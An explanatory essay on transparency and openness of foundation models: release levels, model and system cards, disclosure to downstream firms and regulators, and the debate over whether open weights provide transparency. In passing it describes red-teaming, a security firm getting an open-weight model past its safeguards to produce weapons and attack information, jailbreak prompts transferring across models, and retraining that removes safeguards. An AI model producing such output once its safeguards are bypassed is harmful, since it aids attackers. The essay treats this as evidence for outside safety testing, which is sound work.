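# Transparency about the risks of foundation models, and whether open release provides it

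## What transparency and openness mean for a foundation model

A foundation model is a large artificial intelligence (AI) model that one organisation trains on broad data and that others adapt to many tasks. The models inside chatbots such as ChatGPT are the most familiar examples. Others generate images or video, steer robots or predict the structure of proteins. European Union law calls these general-purpose AI models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a government-mandated scientific review by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), also uses the term "general-purpose AI".

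Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, so few organisations do it. Most businesses that want the technology build on a model that someone else trained. They did not choose its training data or watch its developers test it. Their knowledge of the model depends on its transparency, which is how much the developers disclose about it, and its openness, which is how much of it outsiders can obtain and examine.

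### From data to products

A foundation model's developer is the organisation that trains it and decides how to release it. Developers first gather text, images and audio, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out some harmful or private material. They run this data through a neural network, a web of simple computing units with connections of varying strength. When the network makes mistakes, the training program adjusts these strengths, which are called the model's weights. Anyone with the weights, the architecture (the plan of how the units connect), a little supporting code and a powerful enough computer can run the model without the developer's help.

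This stage, called pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. It produces a base model, which developers then refine in post-training by training it on chosen examples and rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify as correct.

Apertus is a family of models from a group of Swiss institutions led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the project trained its first version on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments into which software cuts text, in more than 1,000 languages. For version 1.5, the team continued training from the old weights, with roughly 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller of its two models and 2 trillion for the larger, and added images and audio. A model made by altering another, whether by the original developer or someone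 else, is a derivative model. Merging the weights of several models or compressing a model to fit on cheaper hardware also produces a derivative.

Before release, the developer tests the model. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, measure what it can do. If some of a benchmark's questions were also in the training data, the model may have memorised the answers and so score too high. The share of questions in both is called the train-test overlap. Risk evaluations test whether the model can cause or enable a specified harm, such as a break-in to a computer network. Testers also attack the model's safeguards with role-play, misleading instructions and repeated questions, which is called red-teaming. Outside experts take part in some of this work, but much of it stays inside the companies, as Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*,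 an article on OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

A tested model needs at least a user interface to become a product, and the EU's AI Act reserves the term "AI system" for a model with such additions. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. OpenAI builds ChatGPT on its own models, while a downstream developer builds a product or service on someone else's. Such a developer might be a retailer that rents a model to run a customer-service chatbot on its website. The shoppers who use the chatbot are at the end of the chain and may not know whose model answers them.

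### Information about a model, and the model itself

Transparency means access to information about a model and its developer. That access may be public or limited to a specific party, such as a regulator. Openness means public access to the model's components, including at least its weights.

*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024), which came out of a meeting of some forty specialists, usefully separates the parts of a model from their attributes. It counts three kinds of parts: datasets, code and weights. Documentation, licences and safeguards are attributes that any part can have. A developer can therefore publish a part without documenting it, or document a part without publishing it.

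In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, provided transparency without openness. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes, in more than 200 pages, what the model can do and how the company tested it for danger. Anthropic sells access to the model but does not publish the weights, so readers can learn what the company says it found but cannot download the model.

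Meta's Llama models are openly available but not fully transparent. Anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download the weights and the code that runs them, then use and modify the models on their own machine. Meta did not release the training datasets or the training code, so users cannot look up which texts the models were trained on.

Transparency and openness overlap, since a published training set is both part of the model and a source of information about it. But weights are billions of numbers, and no one can read a list of data sources, a test result or a known weakness directly from them.

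### Levels of release

Researchers usually treat release as a scale. Irene Solaiman's 2023 scale has six levels, and Bengio and colleagues use seven. Both scales run from a model that no outsider can use to one whose parts can all be downloaded for free.

Some models are never released. Axios, a news site, reported in 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased internal models, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Outsiders have no access to such models and know only what the company or its staff choose to reveal.

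The next levels are services. The developer keeps the model on its own computers, or on those of a hosting company, and customers send it requests through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets their own software send the requests. Some developers also let customers train a private variant on their own examples without giving them the weights. A model that people can reach only in these ways is a closed model. The service often includes more than the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) lists components that a provider may add out of the customer's sight, including filters, web search and a system prompt, which is a block of instructions that the provider places ahead of the customer's text. The provider can also replace the model with a newer version under the same name.

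A company can sell access to a model to all paying customers or only to some, and it can do both with the same model. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a technical blog's digest of the vendors' own pages, Anthropic sells its current top model to the general public as Claude Fable 5.2. It offers the same model with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, under the name Claude Mythos 5.2, only to organisations that pass a verification programme and to certain business customers.

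An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. The download normally includes enough code to run the model. Users can run it on their own machines, alter it, or rent it from any company that hosts it. The developer cannot take the model back once people have saved copies. The open ecosystem consists of the developers, hosts, researchers and users who share and build on openly released models.

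A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and training record. The record includes the settings of the training run and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Some developers also include the logs. For Apertus 1.5, a fully open model from October 2026, the team published the weights, the intermediate checkpoints, the training and data-preparation code, the tests, and a list of the datasets with their versions and licences. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release from September, with checkpoints from every major stage, training settings, data mixtures, code and test procedures. The Allen Institute for AI was as open with its Olmo 3 models, which also come with the training logs, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*.

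| Level | Who can use it | Weights | Code | Training data | Training record | Model at this level, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | The developer | No | No | No | No | Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Restricted service | Approved customers | No | No | No | No | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Public service | Any customer | No | No | No | No | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) |
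| Open-weight | Anyone, on their own machine or a host's | Yes | Enough to run the model | Optional | Optional | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) |
| Fully open | Anyone, on their own machine or a host's | Yes | Yes, including training code | Yes | Yes | Apertus 1.5 |

The columns from weights to training record show the minimum a developer publishes at each level. The status of the two services comes from TecAdmin, and that of the Nvidia model comes from UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, which relays a TechCrunch report on tests of open and closed models.

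Many releases don't match any one row exactly. A developer may publish its training code but not its data, or publish the data for only some stages of training. Releases also differ in their licences, which govern what people may do with the parts they obtain. Apertus 1.5 has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but people must agree to an acceptable-use policy before downloading the weights. Bengio and colleagues put models with use restrictions in a separate level, just below fully open.

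"Open source" has no agreed place on this scale. The Open Source Initiative, which has long maintained the definition of open-source software, has published a version for AI. According to the glossary in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), this version requires the weights, the architecture, the code to run the model and "sufficiently detailed data information", but not necessarily the complete training data. Everyday usage is looser, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cautions that the bare label "open" often overstates how transparent a release is.

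### The documents

Most of what outsiders learn about a model reaches them through documents that the developer writes.

A model card is a short document that the developer publishes with the model. It describes the model's intended uses, test results and limitations. The card's main readers are the people who will build with the model. The Apertus cards, for example, include instructions for use and list the software that can run the model.

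A system card is longer and covers the developer's risk tests and safeguards for a model or a product. Its readers include safety researchers, policymakers and journalists as well as customers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the evaluations the company ran before release, starting with those its own safety policy prescribes. The terms are not always used strictly, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's 200-page system card a "model card". Developers sometimes revise a system card after release. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised it six days later to explain how some of the tests related to the model's training and to warn that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

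A technical report is the engineers' account of how they built the model. They write it mainly for other researchers and focus on new methods and benchmark results. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) notes that developers published such reports before model cards became common, and that many now publish both. The authors decide how much to include. The Apertus 1.5 report covers the data for each training stage, the energy used in training, the model's limitations and the manual tests for dangerous uses done before release. A company that regards its methods as trade secrets will leave much of that out.

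A training-data summary describes the sources of the training data without releasing the data. It serves readers who want to know what a model was trained on, such as publishers and authors whose work the developer may have collected. The Apertus team followed the EU's template for transparency documentation under the AI Act for version 1.0.

Large developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out how they plan to manage risks as their models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Anthropic also issues periodic risk reports.

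### Who receives the information

Public information is available to everyone, including researchers, journalists, competitors and people who mean harm. All the documents above are public in this sense. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by Stanford researchers, scores developers on 100 yes-or-no disclosure indicators using evidence that is also public.

The customer is whoever obtains the model to use it or build on it, often a downstream developer. Customers need some routine information, such as which version the service runs, how much text the model accepts at once, and when the developer will retire it. A paying customer can also ask for more under a contract that keeps the answers confidential. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has no contract and may be unknown to the developer. The Apertus team's download page, however, records who accepted the use policy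 and lets the team send them updates.

A developer can give a regulator information it would not publish, such as trade secrets or the details of a dangerous flaw. In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office regulates these models. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and other developers have signed a code of practice under the AI Act, committing to track and document serious incidents and report them to that office. Such a report can make a model more transparent to the regulator while customers and the public learn nothing.

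## Why downstream users and regulators need to know a model's risks and limitations

A fact about a model is worth disclosing if knowing it would change someone's decision. The people making these decisions usually know much less about the model than its developer does. The developer has seen all the test results and chosen which ones to publish, while a customer sees a price, some benchmark scores and perhaps a demonstration.

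In some markets, sellers know the quality of the goods and buyers don't. Economists' standard account of such markets is called the "market for lemons". The usual example is used cars, where the bad ones are called lemons. A buyer who can't tell a good car from a lemon will pay only what an average car is worth. Some owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so average quality falls, buyers offer less, and more good cars leave the market.

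In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested part of this account on 330 people. Each participant made 30 judgements, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or a skin lesion looked cancerous, and could answer each one alone or hand it to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones ("lemons") about 15%. Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system and for one lemon in three, just as a weak product can score well on a benchmark.

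The label's usefulness depended on how many of the ten systems were lemons. With three lemons, a system with a high label had a seven in eight chance of being good. With six the chance was two in three, and with nine it was one in four. People who saw labels didn't use the AI systems more often than people who saw only names, but they chose better ones. They got about 1.2 more answers right out of ten in the market with three lemons and 0.8 more in the market with six. With nine lemons the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. People who saw only names learned little about how common lemons were, even though they saw after every question whether the answer was right.

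The experiment kept prices fixed, so we can't learn from it whether good sellers would leave. The researchers also made sure every label was accurate, whereas AI developers mostly report their own scores.

### The downstream developer

A downstream developer chooses a model, decides what safeguards to add and answers to customers for the result. Suppose a firm uses a model to handle 10,000 customer cases a month, 80% in English and 20% in Spanish. The model's developer has published an average error rate of 3.2%, from tests with the same mix of languages.

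| Language | Cases a month | Error rate | Errors a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8,000 | 2% | 160 |
| Spanish | 2,000 | 8% | 160 |
| Both | 10,000 | 3.2% | 320 |

Half of the 320 errors fall on the fifth of customers who write in Spanish, and the firm can't see this from the average. Suppose a rival model has an error rate of 4% in both languages. Judging by the averages, the firm would reject it. If the firm knew the rates for each language, it could keep the first model for English and use the rival for Spanish, which would cut the total to 240 errors. Or it could keep only the first model and have staff check the 2,000 Spanish cases each month, where they would see 160 errors, compared with about 64 in 2,000 cases chosen at random.

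The firm would have decided differently if it had known the error rate for each language and the number of test cases behind it. The number matters because an 8% rate could come from four errors in 50 cases, and the true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. The firm also needs to know the mix of languages in the test. If only 5% of the developer's test cases had been in Spanish, the same model would have had a published average error rate of 2.3%.

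The firm could run this test itself. With 300 Spanish cases and checked answers, it would expect to find about 24 errors, compared with six at the English error rate. But it would have to suspect the problem first, and every other customer with Spanish-speaking users would have to repeat the work. Customers also can't learn some facts by testing, such as whether the benchmark questions were in the training data.

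People who build products seem to want more of this information when they have to choose a model. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 end users, 94 builders and 56 policymakers. The builders first imagined a low-stakes request for information and picked the three kinds of disclosure they would find most useful. Of these builders, 56% picked at least one item about how the model was made or overseen, such as training data, benchmarks or independent audits. When they imagined choosing between models, 77% did. Customers like these can press a developer for answers, which may be part of why companies that sell mainly to businesses score above average in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan and Klyman, 2025).

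Firms that build on a model also need to know its flaws to choose safeguards. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, requested by California's governor, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) give the example of an image model that readily produces sexual images of children. Anyone who has built an application on that model should check whether the application does the same. The report also notes that a prompt that gets around one model's safeguards often works on others. A firm that hears of such a flaw can add a filter or switch the feature off before customers run into it.

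Disclosure also affects liability. Customers harmed by an error will usually complain to the firm whose name is on the service. If the developer had published the limitation, the firm had a chance to act on it, and a court may hold that against the firm. If the developer knew of the limitation and did not disclose it, the firm may have a claim against the developer, but it would need evidence of what the developer knew, and the developer holds the records.

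### The end user

An end user mostly has to decide how far to trust an answer, and the harm from trusting too much depends on the question. In Smith and colleagues' survey, 44% of end users picked limits on what the system should be used for as one of their three most useful disclosures when the question was about health, compared with 12% in the low-stakes case. Knowing those limits can help a person decide when to call a doctor instead of relying on the chatbot.

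Little of what developers publish reaches end users. Only 29% of end users in the survey knew of system cards, compared with 73% of builders, and only 28% thought current practice met their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. The largest gap for end users was in labels that show how confident the system is in an answer, which they rated as highly important but few thought their tools had.

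The survey measured what people believed was available, and 121 of the 400 respondents couldn't say whether anyone had independently audited their tool. So the gaps it reports partly reflect existing information that people never find, and a longer system card would do little about that. In the example above, a line on the screen offering to have a person check the answer would help a Spanish-speaking customer, but the firm will only think to add it if it knows about the 8%.

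### The outside researcher

Outside researchers check a developer's claims and look for problems it missed. In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues give three reasons for wanting this help: there are thousands of outside researchers, their backgrounds are more varied than those of a company's own testers, and they have no commercial tie to the developer.

To check a published score, a researcher needs the prompts, the test code, the exact model version and some knowledge of the training data. Wan and Klyman found that companies tend to publish evaluation results but say little about their methods or about train-test overlap, and that outsiders often can't reproduce the results. A researcher who gets a different score can't tell whether the developer made a mistake, used a different prompt or tested a different version, and customers continue to choose models based on scores that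 no one outside the company has confirmed.

Researchers also need to know what they are allowed to do. Many companies' terms of service forbid the probing that safety research requires, and a company can ban researchers who do it or threaten them with legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing.

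### The regulator

Regulators don't have the staff to examine every model. The California report argues that knowing how developers test and protect their models lets a government decide where to focus enforcement. If a developer publishes tests for help with biological weapons but none for cyberattacks, an inspector can start with cyberattacks. The same information helps lawmakers judge whether they need a new rule or whether developers already do what it would require. Governments also buy AI services, so they need the same information as other customers.

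To prove a breach, a regulator needs a record of what the firm promised and evidence of what it did. Sometimes a missing document is enough. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, Google was very late in publishing the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. British lawmakers raised the issue because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents. It is much harder to prove that a published document is false. For that, a regulator needs the test logs, its own tests or an employee willing to talk, so the California report recommends whistleblower protection alongside disclosure.

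Downstream users and regulators can't compare firms' risks when some firms publish nothing. Stanford HAI reports that xAI and Midjourney, the maker of an image generator, disclosed no information about their models' risks. When a firm discloses nothing, a regulator can't tell whether it tested thoroughly and found little or never tested.

Regulators also want to learn of dangers early, but the evidence is scattered among many downstream firms. If chatbots at twenty pharmacies recommend the same dangerous dose and all use the same model, the model is probably at fault, but each pharmacy sees only its own case, which looks like an isolated mistake. For this reason Bommasani and colleagues recommend adverse event reporting, in which firms and users send reports of harm to a body that collects them. Such a system needs rules on which events count, what a report must contain, who has to file one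 and who may read it. Confidentiality can make people more willing to report. NASA, for instance, collects confidential reports of aviation safety incidents on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

### How disclosure is supposed to lead to change

In each of these cases, someone has to receive the information in a form they can use and then act on it. *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposed a standard report that every developer would publish at regular intervals, modeled on the transparency reports of social media companies. Google published the first such report in 2010, with figures on government requests to remove content or hand over information, and 88 technology companies had published one by 2021.

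The proposal has six design principles. Social media reports already met three fairly well. They put the information in one place, arranged it under predictable headings and, in the best cases, gave the context needed to interpret it. They mostly failed on the other three, because companies chose what to report, used different measures and often left out how they had calculated their figures. To fix this, Bommasani and colleagues propose that all developers report on the 100 indicators of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A developer that declined to report on an indicator would keep the heading, say that it was withholding the information and, where possible, explain why.

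Developers also need to report their evaluation method, as an example in the proposal shows. Google published a comparison of its Gemini model and OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a widely used benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. According to the proposal, Google had prompted Gemini with 32 examples and had it reason step by step, while GPT-4's score came from five examples and ordinary prompting. Different software versions of the same benchmark can also produce different scores, and sometimes a different ranking of models.

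Each transparency indicator is meant to bring its own benefits. Information on training data helps people trace a model's biases and helps courts decide copyright cases. Information on labour practices lets the workers who label data organise for better conditions. Figures on computing power show what a leading model costs to build, and so whether a government could control who builds one by licensing access to chips. Published evaluations help everyone understand what models can do and what risks they carry. Figures on usage show which industries and countries a model affects and whether power is concentrating in a few companies. Some of these benefits require only one developer to disclose, but others, such as spotting a trend across the industry, require many.

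The published figures change little unless someone sues, organises or writes a rule, and according to the proposal, other reforms would have to follow. The proposal doesn't account for the cost of producing the reports, which was considerable for social media companies.

The California report deals more directly with how disclosure leads to accountability. It treats transparency as a means to that end and argues for a "trust but verify" policy, under which developers report what they know and independent parties check it. Its main evidence is historical. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for work that cast public doubt on the harm. When the United States first regulated them, in 1966, they lobbied successfully for a one-line warning on each packet. Oil companies' scientists forecast global warming with considerable accuracy while the companies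 told the public that the science was uncertain.

These cases show that a company with something to sell may keep quiet about a danger it understands. They are weaker evidence that disclosure alone would have solved the problem. Strong independent studies linking smoking to lung cancer were public by the 1950s, and the companies still managed to confuse people. Unlike the tobacco companies, AI developers may not know the dangers of their products. The California report also says that developers can disclose only what they know, and that they don't fully understand a technology this new. That is a reason to want outside testing as well as disclosure.

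The report also argues that developers should usually disclose information to the public, not only to officials, because journalists, academics and ordinary citizens are often the first to notice harm. It adds that disclosure benefits careful companies, because if everyone can check each firm's safety measures, a firm that cuts corners will stand out and rivals may compete to be safer.

The usual objections to disclosure are that it gives away trade secrets, helps attackers and slows companies down. Bommasani and colleagues reply that the industry is so secretive that it could disclose much more before any of these became a serious problem. Competitors already know some of what developers withhold, and companies already produce much of the rest for internal use. Where a fact is truly sensitive, the developer could give it to the government in confidence. This argument seems right for a figure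 like an error rate by language, from which a competitor would learn very little. It is less convincing for training data, because disclosing it can expose a developer to copyright claims.

### When disclosure becomes marketing

A more serious objection is that companies asked to describe their own products will advertise them. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied a case where this could easily happen. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, has a form, the AI FactSheet, for companies that want to sell AI systems to its members. Its 23 open-ended questions cover topics such as training data, performance and bias, and the coalition keeps a public, searchable register of the answers.

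The researchers interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, and collected 39 completed FactSheets. Two researchers scored each FactSheet from 1 to 3 on several topics, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 got full marks on that topic. They did badly on the facts a buyer would need to judge quality. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. On performance, 21 gave no results, though 18 of them named a measure. None of the vendors that gave results had used a public dataset, so a buyer couldn't compare their figures. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", and another promised to "revolutionize government operations".

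The interviews help to explain this. Some vendors saw the public register as a way to advertise, and one wanted as many people as possible to see the form. Vendors also worried that competitors would read anything technical they wrote, since public records laws can force an agency to release it. Many had built their products on another company's foundation model and couldn't describe its training data because nobody had told them what was in it.

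The forms were still of some use, because officials could follow up on vague answers and some vendors said more once they trusted the agency. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend keeping the FactSheet to start that conversation, but they advise against certifying products based on it. They suggest relying instead on independent audits, pilot projects and tests that the agencies run themselves.

One reply to the objection is that the form's question was too open-ended. A vendor can write almost anything in a text box about performance, but it has much less room when asked, "What is the error rate in Spanish on this test set, and how many cases did you use?" The buyer can then compare the answer with a rival's, or see that the vendor refused to give one.

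The FactSheet study didn't test the effect of requiring a specific measure, because it gave every vendor the same open questions. It suggests future research on New York City's bias audit rules, which specify the measure to use. The experiment with simulated AI systems offers some support for such a requirement. People made better choices when they saw one comparable figure for each system, even though the figures misled them about some low-quality systems. But those figures were accurate, and figures that vendors report themselves might not be.

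The social media platform X, formerly Twitter, no longer updates its voluntary transparency page. But the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report specific figures, including how many content moderators they have for each language. Bommasani and colleagues note in their 2024 proposal that X's first report listed more than 2,000 moderators whose main language was English and at most two each for Dutch, Italian, Polish and several other languages. A single worldwide total would have hidden this difference, just as the 3.2% average did for the firm's Spanish-speaking customers.

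A vendor can't answer even a well-chosen question if it lacks the information. A company that builds on someone else's model can measure its own product's error rate in Spanish, but only the model's developer can say what the model was trained on.

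## The case that open ecosystems provide transparency

Supporters of open release propose another way to help a firm that can't learn enough about the model it builds on. They want the developer to release the model itself so that the firm, or a researcher unknown to the developer, can examine it. They expect flaws to be found because many people will look for them, whatever the developer discloses in a model card.

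### Five properties of open models

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, make the academic case. They count every open-weight model as open. The 25 authors come from universities, non-profits and companies, and some work for organisations that release open models, such as Meta and the research group EleutherAI. They name five properties that set open models apart from closed ones:

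- Broader access. Almost anyone can get the weights. A developer may restrict who downloads them, but the restrictions are hard to enforce, as Meta found in March 2023 when the weights of its first LLaMA model leaked.
- Greater customisability. Users can retrain, compress or trim the model, and they can also train away its safeguards.
- Local use. Users can run and adapt the model on their own hardware, so a hospital or a bank needn't send confidential data to another company.
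- No recall. The developer can't revoke existing copies.
- Little monitoring. By default the developer doesn't see what people do with the model, although companies that host it may be able to help.

Kapoor and colleagues argue that these properties bring several benefits, including faster science, more competition and transparency. They argue that widely available weights improve transparency by letting outside researchers, auditors and journalists investigate a model more deeply. They add that the groups most likely to suffer from a model's mistakes are often underrepresented among its developers, so outsiders may notice harms that the developers miss.

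Kapoor and colleagues credit broad access for this transparency, but testers also benefit from running models locally and from the developer's inability to withdraw released weights. Someone who runs a model on their own machine doesn't need an account that the developer could close, and can test the model without an external filter. Kapoor and colleagues mention a 2022 study that simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech. The researchers needed a model without safety filters because most closed services would have suppressed the outputs they wanted to study. Saved weights also stay the same, so another team can repeat a test years later, whereas closed developers regularly retire old models.

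Tests run through a provider's service are harder to trust. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers often can't tell which version of a model they are testing, whether customers use the same version, or whether its safeguards work differently outside the test. The provider may also monitor their work.

The lack of monitoring has the opposite effect. A developer that can't see how people use its model can't report on it either.

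### The industry letter of July 2026

Two years later, companies took up the argument to influence US policy. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the trigger was Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese labs that had allegedly stolen American research through distillation (training one model on another's outputs).

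On 24 July a group of companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). It launched with 25 signatories, not including OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. OpenAI and Google had signed by 27 July, but Anthropic had still not signed in August. Reported totals differ largely because the list kept growing. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft, which hosts the letter, counted more than 270 on 3 August.

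The letter opens with the history of open-source software. The signatories write that a few pioneers in the 1980s challenged the belief that companies had to keep tight control of their code, and that the software that grew out of this movement now supports most of the internet. They want the United States to make a similar choice with AI.

The letter is mostly about access, competition and customers' control over their technology, but it discusses transparency in its passages on safety. The signatories claim that open models increase transparency and let many teams find and repair vulnerabilities, while closed models can fail "in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They add that open-source software showed that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". They admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of weights after release and altered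 versions are hard to trace.

The signatories offer no evidence that open weights have made AI models more transparent, and signing commits no company to publish weights, training data or test results. OpenAI and Google, which both offer some open-weight models, could sign without changing how they release their flagship products. Many other signatories would profit from wider use of open models, including Nvidia and AMD, which sell chips to run them, and Together AI, which hosts them for customers. These interests are a reason to check each step of the argument.

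### The argument in four premises

Neither the paper nor the letter lays the argument out formally, but both rely on something like this:

1. Anyone can inspect an open model.
2. Many inspectors with varied backgrounds find problems that the developer missed.
3. The inspectors' findings become public.
4. Developers and users act on the findings.

If all four premises are true, people who depend on a model can learn about its flaws even when the developer would prefer not to disclose them. Publishing the weights alone makes the first premise roughly true, but the other three depend on work that nobody is obliged to do.

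Tan and colleagues call weights "inert" for anyone without the money, computers and engineers to run them. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that the largest models are mainly dangerous in the hands of well-resourced attackers, because running and retraining them takes so much computing power and expertise. They work for Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. The same requirements would prevent a local newspaper or a consumer group from auditing one of these models.

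The more people who test a model, the more likely it is that someone will find an obscure flaw. Suppose each tester has a 1% chance of spotting it. Ten testers working independently have about a 10% chance of catching it, a hundred have a 63% chance, and a thousand are almost certain to. These odds assume that the testers don't all look in the same place, so varied backgrounds matter too. If a thousand people run the same English benchmark, none of them will discover that the model makes four times as many errors in Spanish.

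Open release lets more people test a model, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds. Kapoor and colleagues cite earlier audits of digital technology to show that outside testers notice what developers miss. One is the 2018 *Gender Shades* study, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial software for classifying faces by gender was least accurate for darker-skinned women. The study is good evidence that outside scrutiny is valuable, but it doesn't show that auditors need a model's weights, because Buolamwini and Gebru tested the products without them. Safety testing also takes steady funding, and Tan and colleagues doubt that volunteers and poorly funded organisations can provide it.

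Whether a finding becomes public depends on who makes it. Academics build careers on publishing. A firm that finds a flaw in the model behind its own product may prefer to fix it quietly, and a criminal has reason to keep it secret. Security companies often publish, partly because it advertises their services. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how one of them, Mindgard, took a week to get past the safeguards of Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi 2.6, which then produced dangerous information about weapons and attacks. Mindgard published an account and alerted Moonshot, but said it got no reply. Moonshot didn't answer CBS News either.

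Outsiders in that case inspected a model, found a serious flaw and told the public, but nobody outside Moonshot knows whether the company acted on the finding. The testers began by manipulating the model's instructions, which people can also attempt on many closed models. The case is therefore stronger evidence for letting outsiders test models than for publishing weights.

Another difficulty with the fourth premise is that a fix may not reach the people who need it. A company that runs a closed model can update it for every customer at once, but Tse and colleagues acknowledge that an updated open-weight model helps only the downstream developers who adopt it.

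Supporters reply that users needn't wait for the developer. In Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, Mazin Gilbert of the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation argues that people can fix vulnerabilities because they can see them. He adds that a business is responsible for securing whatever system it deploys. The firm with too many errors in Spanish, for instance, could train an open model further on its own Spanish cases without asking permission. It would then have to repeat its safety tests, because Tse and colleagues warn that further training can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new data is harmless.

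Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputes that openness favours safety. In a response that Anthropic published three days after the letter, he agrees that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but he thinks they are at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop as to improve safety. For example, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while building a defence would take years. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

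Amodei has a commercial interest too, and he overstates his opponents' claim. He says they assert that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop, but they wrote only that open weights allow many people to work on safeguards. Still, his objection is strong where a flaw can do great harm before anyone repairs it. It is much weaker against publicising a high error rate in Spanish, which helps users and is of little use to an attacker.

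### What the weights leave out

Kapoor and colleagues qualify their argument, writing that weights make some kinds of transparency possible, such as outside tests of a model's risks, but don't guarantee that anyone will carry out those tests. Weights also don't guarantee information about how the developer made the model, such as data sources, labour practices and energy use. They don't show what happened after release either, such as which markets the model affected or what harm it did.

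A supporter might answer that scrutiny of the weights keeps developers honest in their documentation. Tse and colleagues count outsiders' ability to look for discrepancies between a developer's claims and its model's behavior as a benefit. But if a developer publishes weights without any test results, outsiders have no claims to check. If it publishes scores but not the training data, they can rerun the benchmark but can't check how much the test data overlaps with the training data.

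For this reason, Kapoor and colleagues don't treat open weights as a substitute for documentation. They observe that no one has settled how the developer and the users of an open model should divide responsibility for its safety, so they ask developers to disclose which safety measures they have taken and which they leave to others. In the 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index, developers of major open models tended to be more transparent than developers of closed ones, but publishing weights doesn't oblige a company to be transparent in other ways.

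### The comparison with open-source software

The July letter draws much of its appeal from the success of open-source software, but models differ from software in ways that matter here. Programmers write software as source code, which other programmers can read. If someone suspects that a login page accepts expired passwords, they can find the lines that check the date, see the mistake and correct it. Others can then compare the two versions to confirm the fix.

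If a model performs worse in Spanish, no one can find a line of code that causes it. Basdevant and colleagues explain that a model's behaviour depends on its algorithms, code, hardware and datasets together, and that people can't necessarily observe these influences by inspecting the finished system. They leave open whether the training data should count as source code. Repairing a model also differs from repairing ordinary software, because there seems to be no simple way to remove the influence of fraudulent training data without retraining the whole model.

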